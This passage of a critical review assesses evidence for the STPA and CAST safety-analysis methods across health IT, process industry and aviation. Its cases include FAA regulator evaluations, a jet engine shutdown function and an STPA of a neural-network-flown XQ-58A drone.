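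Other nuclear researchers use the methods without Thomas. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) applied CAST to the accidental start of an emergency diesel generator at a partner's plant, and STPA to a generic maintenance system. This is evidence that the methods have spread, but the laboratory wanted to improve plants and did not compare methods.

### Laboratory results and hospital alerts

The health care studies apply STPA to whole organisations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to know why laboratory data sometimes harms patients and contracted the work through Synensys, a company in Georgia. According to MIT's *Improving patient safety using principles of aerospace engineering*, Leveson led the MIT team, which included Thomas, a research engineer, and two graduate students.

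American laboratories analyse more than 12 billion tests a year. A doctor usually orders a test in the patient's electronic record, which sends a coded message to the laboratory's computer, and the result returns by a similar route. The systems often come from different vendors and use different names for the same thing, so a positive result may appear as "confirmed", "detected" or "screen positive".

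For *FDA System Safety within Laboratory Data Exchanges End of Base Year Report* (2023), Powell, Leveson and colleagues built their control structure from interviews with 50 people, including regulators, doctors, laboratory staff, software vendors and patients. None of them had a complete view of the system. The researchers identified several hundred unsafe control actions and concentrated on 42. One was a hospital or laboratory updating its software to a version incompatible with other systems. The hospital or laboratory may have good reasons for the update, and the harm may reach a patient elsewhere.

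The researchers traced the scenarios to six systemic factors:

- scattered or missing oversight
- weak data standards
- a mistaken belief that laboratory data and health software carry little risk
- local fixes that ignore the rest of the system
- too little regulatory attention to software safety
- poor communication

They made 13 recommendations. The main ones were to make someone responsible for the gaps between agencies, create a national database of safety problems with health software, and have one federal office oversee that software's safety.

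Powell and colleagues concede that people in health care already knew about these problems. Their analysis adds reasoning that links each recommendation to specific ways patients could be harmed. The interviewees and other participants checked whether the scenarios were reasonable, but nobody has shown that the changes would reduce injuries.

APHL's *2024-01-09 SHIELD Topic#2 Meeting Notes* (2024) record that members of SHIELD, the FDA-backed programme to harmonise laboratory data, discussed the report. Riki Merrick objected that the bodies that write data standards already had well-established feedback loops, and that the big issue was getting people to adopt the standards. Keith Campbell of the FDA replied that the interviewees had reported a lack of appropriate feedback. Both could be right, since a feedback channel may exist without reaching the people who need it.

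The FDA paid for more research. MIT's *System Safety of Over-the-Counter and Point-of-Care Testing* (2024) extends the analysis to tests done at home or beside the patient, where the researchers found that health agencies collect data inconsistently and make little use of it. Harrington, Thomas and colleagues investigated a case involving laboratory data in *Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) of an Adverse Event* (2024). These studies show that the agency remained interested, but not that it has adopted any of the 13 recommendations.

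#### The Department of Veterans Affairs

Thomas is the first-named author of a September 2025 report on software at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the US armed forces. The software follows rules to give clinicians alerts and reminders, such as a warning that two drugs interact. Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, found seven systemic factors behind its weaknesses:

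1. **Feedback:** Nobody routinely monitors how well the rules perform, and detailed logs disappear after 30 days.
2. **Reaction instead of prevention:** The technical team usually learns that a rule is broken when a clinician chooses to report it.
3. **Resources:** Three or four people manage about 4,000 rules, on computers that are already under strain.
4. **Oversight:** Neither the VA nor its vendor carries out an effective hazard analysis, and no government rule appears to require one.
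5. **Competing priorities:** Different specialties want the same rule to do different things.
6. **Ownership:** No one has formal responsibility for keeping a rule up to date and checking that it helps.
7. **Learning:** Investigations of harm to patients do not send their findings to the technical team, even when a rule was the cause.

One rule automatically updates the patient weight that the software uses to calculate drug doses. The rule is useful on hospital wards, where staff often forget to enter the weight. But cancer specialists need the weight to stay fixed during a course of chemotherapy. If it is updated during a routine visit to another doctor, the treatment plan can become inaccurate, and someone has to review it again by hand. Like the Mars lander's software, the rule causes problems even though it works as its designers intended.

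Thomas and colleagues recommend that the VA appoint an owner for the rules, look for problems before they reach patients, coordinate better with the vendor, hire enough staff, and have investigators check whether a rule contributed to an accident. The search for problems includes a hazard analysis, which seems well justified here.

It is less clear how much of this needed STPA. A manager could have learned in one meeting that four people were looking after 4,000 rules. STPA was probably more useful for connecting the staffing problem with the missing owner and the lost feedback, so that the VA would not treat hiring as a complete solution.

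A companion report, *A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology* (Leveson, Thomas and colleagues, 2025), sets out a general structure for managing safety and leaves the details to the VA. The VA's health service paid for part of that research. It is unclear whether the department has put any of the five recommendations into practice.

### Comparisons with other methods

The best-designed comparison among Thomas's own studies comes from the process industry, which includes chemical plants and refineries. Engineers there commonly use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team reviews a design and asks what would happen if, say, a pipe carried too much flow or none. In 2022 Faisal Jamal, Kamran Arif, Arooba Arooj and Thomas reported a blind comparison of HAZOP and STPA. Two independent, qualified teams analysed the same real system, one using HAZOP and the other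 using STPA. Neither team knew about the system's flaws, which had already caused a costly incident.

The STPA team found hazardous behaviour by people and automation that the HAZOP team missed. According to MIT's summary, STPA also led to recommendations that would have prevented the incident, which HAZOP did not produce. The comparison is much better evidence than a worked example, because both teams faced the same task without knowing the answer.

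The comparison covered only one system, with one team for each method. The STPA team may have been better, and ruling that out would require several teams for each method. The summary also lists only what HAZOP missed, so it doesn't show whether the HAZOP team found anything that the STPA team did not.

This study also shares a selection problem with the NRC exercises and the pump controller. In each case, the researchers started from a system that had already gone wrong in a way its designers had not foreseen. Such cases can show that STPA finds problems other methods miss, but not how often it does so or what it would miss in systems where an older method had worked.

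The other concern is that Thomas co-authored most of this work, and comparisons by people outside Leveson's group would help address it. In his NRC report, Thomas cites a 2013 study by the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body, as independent support for his argument that STPA can be more effective than fault trees and failure mode analysis for hazards with systemic causes. That claim is narrower than Leveson's in the Handbook.

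The institute has since published guidance to help companies use STPA, and in 2020 Thomas and the institute's Matt Gibson gave a joint talk on industry trials of the method. The institute's engineers evidently thought STPA was worth adopting, so its later trials are less independent than the 2013 study.

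## Aviation: the regulators' evaluation and an aircraft flown by a neural network

Aviation regulators already require a safety assessment before they approve an aircraft, so they need to know whether STPA finds dangers that this assessment misses. In 2013 MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research centre, gave the FAA a review of the method. For the review, Lincoln assessed another MIT laboratory's STPA analysis of interval management, a plan to keep air traffic evenly spaced by adjusting each aircraft's speed.

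Harkleroad, Vela and Kuchar (2013), in *Review of Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Method and Results to Support NextGen*, liked the structured search for unsafe commands, which had identified 43 in the version run from the ground. In the cockpit version, STPA had also found that two aircraft could receive individually safe spacing instructions but still come into conflict where their routes merge.

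The reviewers were less impressed by the last step, turning scenarios into requirements, which they found as ad hoc as in other methods. They expected the full list to contain several hundred requirements, including duplicates, and were not convinced that another trained analyst would produce the same list. STPA also gives no probabilities, which the FAA's safety process requires for new concepts. The reviewers recommended STPA as an additional tool, "not a replacement" for the existing ones.

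The reviewers disclosed that Lincoln Laboratory is part of MIT and had a contract with the laboratory whose work it was reviewing. These ties make their criticisms more credible, since any bias would presumably have favored the work. The reviewers also thought that only a direct comparison with current methods could establish STPA's value.

An MIT group that included Thomas published such a comparison in 2014. The group ran STPA on the wheel braking system used as a worked example in ARP 4761, SAE's guidance on assessing civil aircraft. Thomas sits on the committee revising that guidance. Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015), in *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, argued that the established process has limited effectiveness for complex modern aircraft, where flawed requirements and bad interactions between automated features are hard to spot. Thomas and Van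 Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, listed the gaps this research had found in the standard process: little integration of human factors, missed software behaviour, and incorrect probabilities.

On a mailing list for safety engineers, Matthew Squair pointed out that the group had only rerun a textbook example. Ladkin (2014) replied in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* that rerunning an example is a standard way to compare methods, but was wary of generalising from it. Ladkin agreed with the MIT group that the traditional methods were not good enough. Still, the example in ARP 4761 exists to teach a process, and its writers had no reason to make it exhaustive.

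### The FAA's evaluation

The 2024 report by Thomas and John Van Houdt of the FAA describes a more demanding test, on systems that had already been through approval. About 20 specialists took part, from the FAA, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), Brazil's civil aviation agency (ANAC), ICAO and NASA. More than 80% had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment, so they knew the existing methods well. The project went as follows:

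1. The participants described the problems they faced as regulators and wrote the questions that an evaluation of STPA should answer.
2. They learned STPA in meetings and workshops.
3. They applied it, in groups and alone, to real aircraft systems that had passed the standard assessments.
4. Another team collected reports of what had gone wrong with those systems in service, and the participants saw these only after finishing their analyses.
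5. They compared the STPA results, the standard assessments and the events.
6. They answered their original questions in a survey.

The evaluation's design resembles the exercises Thomas had run for the nuclear regulator, and the main result is the same. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the participants found safety-critical flaws that professional teams using current methods had overlooked. They do not report how many participants found each flaw, so the evaluation does not resolve the Lincoln reviewers' doubt about whether different analysts get the same results.

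### The engine that shuts itself down

The example published in the most detail is a protection function for jet engines. If an engine sticks at high thrust while the pilots are trying to stop, it can push the aircraft off the runway. The function compares the thrust the pilots commanded with the thrust the engine is producing, and shuts the engine down if it is stuck.

In March 2025 the same two authors, vanHoudt and Thomas, in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, listed ways in which this one command can be unsafe. These are some of them:

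| Shutdown command | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Engine stuck at high thrust during a rejected take-off | Aircraft leaves the runway |
| Given | Aircraft in flight | Too little thrust to stay in flight |
| Given | Engine working normally, and the pilots need reverse thrust to stop | Aircraft leaves the runway |
| Given too late | Aircraft already past the speed at which it can safely stop | Aircraft leaves the runway |

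They then work backwards from the in-flight shutdown. For the function to give that command, its process model must wrongly place the aircraft on the ground and must also show an engine stuck at high thrust. Feedback showing high actual thrust and low commanded thrust would produce the second condition.

The analyst next asks how the function could receive that feedback if nothing has broken. One answer is probably that an engine takes time to slow down. When a pilot pulls the thrust lever back sharply, the engine briefly keeps producing high thrust even though the pilot has commanded low thrust. If the function also receives a false indication that the aircraft is on the ground, the conditions for shutting down the engine are met, even though the engine is healthy. The Learjet crash that Thomas uses in his tutorials involved the opposite error, in which a computer registered an aircraft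 on the ground as flying.

vanHoudt and Thomas describe three design flaws of this kind, each of which could stop both engines. One needs two failures with a counter-intuitive combined effect, and another needs a single failure that affects several software systems. The third needs no failure at all, only an interaction between three systems when someone moves the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions. Regulators had approved all of these systems, and the slides add that they "are flying right now".

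The protection function had already caused both engines to flame out, or stop combustion, on two aircraft. The first event, in 2016, caused only a delay, and few people heard about it. In the second, in 2018, the aircraft landed but then sat on the runway because the crew could not restart the engines. Maintenance staff could not find the problem because no component had failed. This second event may be closer to the landing case in the table than to the shutdown in flight.

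This is probably the best evidence for STPA in Thomas's work because of the dates. In 2014, Rolls-Royce presented an STPA study of such a function, in a design that had already passed its reviews and flown for two years. The study found a subtle way for one cause to defeat both engines, plus 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, and the company had to make several late design changes. The two flameouts happened later, on other aircraft whose makers had not used STPA. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, nobody changed anything after the first. The second led to a safety bulletin, new procedures and a software modification, which matched what the STPA study had called for years before.

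The analysis came before the failure here, unlike in most of the nuclear and chemical comparisons. But Thomas matched the prediction to the event himself, and neither account names the aircraft, so outsiders would find the match hard to check. The participants in the FAA project were also working on a case that Thomas knew well by 2023. He could have steered them toward the answer without meaning to, though it is unclear how much of the teaching he did.

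### What the regulators said

All the participants agreed that STPA is a stronger way to identify critical assumptions about automation and about human behaviour. Some other questions divided them a little more:

| Question | Yes | No | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would STPA catch the 737 MAX issues more reliably than current practice? | 69% | 6% | 25% |
| Does it add a capability for technologies such as autonomy and electric vertical take-off aircraft? | 87% | 0% | 13% |
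| Should safety assessments incorporate STPA? | 87% | 0% | 13% |
| Will they? | 75% | 12% | 13% |

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after their software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The percentages fit 16 respondents, in which case 11 said yes, one said no and four did not answer. Thomas and Van Houdt explain that the discussion of the accidents overran and some people missed part of it, which seems a fair reason for the blanks. The "yes" answers are weak evidence in any case, because everyone in the room already knew what was wrong with the aircraft.

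Some of the wording also leaned towards STPA. The question on new technologies began with the statement that they are "well known to present new challenges beyond the capability of today's safety processes", which makes it hard to answer that current methods are adequate.

The report acknowledges other limits. The participants were the people who had time to attend, and they gave their own opinions, not their agencies' positions. None of the exercises covered a full certification project, and the training did not teach anyone enough to lead an STPA. Thomas, the lead author, co-developed the method under evaluation, and Van Houdt was one of the project's two FAA sponsors. The report carries the FAA's usual notice that the findings are not FAA policy.

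The participants also complained about their own agencies. A manufacturer that tries a better method may find new problems in its aircraft, but it has little reason to report them to the regulator, because doing so could lengthen certification and invite scrutiny that its competitors avoid. Waiting for industry to submit STPA results is therefore a poor way for regulators to learn about the method. The FAA, like the nuclear regulator, also had no guidance for companies that wanted to submit an STPA and no detailed criteria for judging one. About 70 staff had attended earlier FAA classes, and most comments were favourable, but one person was "not sure how an oversight org would use" the method directly.

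An appendix lists 60 published uses of STPA in aviation, mostly talks at STAMP workshops. Some go beyond saying that the method was helpful:

- Embraer, the Brazilian aircraft maker, won acceptance for STPA as an alternative way to comply with an aircraft security standard.
- Engineers at Bell meant to add their STPA findings to a standard functional hazard analysis, which examines what happens when each function of an aircraft goes wrong. They found that it had no way to represent some of the unsafe behaviour.
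- In a study by MIT and the US Air Force, separate expert teams analysed an unmanned aircraft that had to avoid other traffic. The functional hazard analysis did not cover five of nine types of unsafe coordination between controllers, which together accounted for about 45% of the known hazardous scenarios.

The third study is closest to a fair test, but the nine types seem to come from the same research that was extending STPA to cover coordination, so STPA would probably do well when tested against them.

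FAA staff recommended that the agency choose a real application, have a joint FAA and industry team analyse it with a qualified facilitator, and use the results in decisions on rules and policy. In March 2025 vanHoudt and Thomas still described pilot programmes as something the participants wanted. It is unclear whether the FAA has started one since.

Thomas has applied CAST to the FAA's decisions. With Clementino Veras Neto and Rodrigo Rose, he studied a hypothetical accident, closely based on a real incident, involving the Sikorsky S-92A, a helicopter used mainly to serve the offshore industry. According to MIT, the S-92A lacks certification for raised helidecks and operates offshore under exemptions that the FAA authorised. The three researchers found unsafe decisions by crews, operators, the manufacturer and the FAA.

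### The XQ-58A

In July 2023 a US Air Force test squadron flew an XQ-58A, a drone in the military's largest size class, under the control of machine learning agents. These were neural networks trained with deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and gradually favours those that earn a higher score. An agent received data on the drone's state, its safety limits and other objects nearby. It returned commands for how fast to roll, how hard to pull up or push down, and how much throttle to use.

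Ryan Bowers, a flight test engineer with the squadron, worked with Thomas on an STPA before the flight. Bowers and Thomas, in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, explain that separate programmes had developed the drone and the agents. The test team had three layers of protection:

- **The drone:** Its flight computer clipped each command to a permitted range and disconnected the agent if speed or altitude passed a limit.
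- **The agent:** It had trained to stay within the limits and could switch itself off.
- **The test procedures:** The remote pilot could disconnect the agent at any time, and the team had agreed when to abort.

The control structure divides the job among several people and programs. A test conductor directs the others by voice. The remote pilot can fly the drone or switch on "autonomy mode". An autonomy operator loads the agent's task, and a pilot in a crewed aircraft flies nearby to watch. The agent must request control from the flight computer. When the agent stops flying, another program levels the drone, steadies its speed and transfers control to the remote pilot.

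Three of the dangers that Bowers and Thomas reported, restated as unsafe control actions, are:

- The agent commands a roll and a pull that are each within limits but unsafe together.
- The agent alternates its commands so that the drone swings further each time.
- The remote pilot does not take control when the agent has stopped flying the drone.

The command limiters would not have stopped the first two, because they checked each command separately and kept no record of earlier ones. The third could happen because the remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing, and "autonomy mode" did not always mean that the agent was in control. According to the abstract of the resulting paper, reproduced in MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, this confusion could have catastrophic consequences, and the handover manoeuvre,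 designed to make the transition safe, introduced unforeseen risks.

The automatic cut-off's speed and altitude limits were also hard to change, so the team could not test the cut-off at a safe margin. They would have had to fly the drone to the real limits.

The team created new safeguards against dangerous combinations of commands and concluded that it needed a new mechanism to keep the drone within its cleared limits. To address the confusion over who was flying, Bowers and Thomas proposed an unambiguous indicator for the remote pilot. The design was largely fixed by then, so the team addressed some problems with what Bowers and Thomas call "band-aids". They describe fixing such problems through test procedures as heavy-handed.

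The analysis took three sessions of four, five and two days, and the first two included training. That is not much time for a new kind of aircraft. The analysis followed the usual airworthiness and safety assessments, so its findings added to theirs, but the authors do not compare STPA with another method used at the same stage. They conclude that STPA "does not need to be the only method", a more modest position than Leveson's in the Handbook.

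### Analysing a network as a black box

Before discussing the drone, Bowers and Thomas teach STPA with a conventional example, an unmanned aircraft landing on a carrier. In the unsafe control action, the software abandons a landing when there is too little fuel for another attempt. It does this because it estimates the wind from the aircraft's sideways motion higher up and calculates that the crosswind is too strong. The remote operator has a report that the wind at the landing site is fine, so they expect a normal landing and do not intervene. An engineer can find this scenario by reading the software's rules and identifying the assumptions behind each one.

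A neural network contains no such list of rules to read, so the XQ-58A team treated the agent as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the protections around it would be sufficient.

This means the findings can remain valid after the agent is retrained. For example, the limiters would miss a dangerous combination of commands whichever network sent it. However, STPA used this way doesn't show how likely the agent is to send a dangerous command or whether it learned something odd in the simulator, so testers have to find that out by other means.

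Assuming the worst is also much easier when something simpler can take over. The XQ-58A had a remote pilot standing by and software that could level the aircraft. If an aircraft needed its network to land, disconnecting the network might be as dangerous as leaving it on, and the analysis could end with a conflict like the one over the steam valve in Thomas's thesis.

Thomas's public statements on AI focus on engineering problems like this. He and Bowers say that machine learning agents "can be difficult to explain" and note that the ones on the XQ-58A moved from simulation to a real aircraft. He and Van Houdt list AI and advanced autonomy among the causes of accidents that STAMP covers.

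Bowers and Thomas also recommend doing STPA while engineers can still change the design. Hobbs and six co-authors (2022) had already tried this for an unmanned aircraft flown by a neural network in formation with a crewed one. They used STPA to work out safety constraints, which a separate system would enforce by preventing collisions and keeping the aircraft inside its permitted area, regardless of the network's commands.
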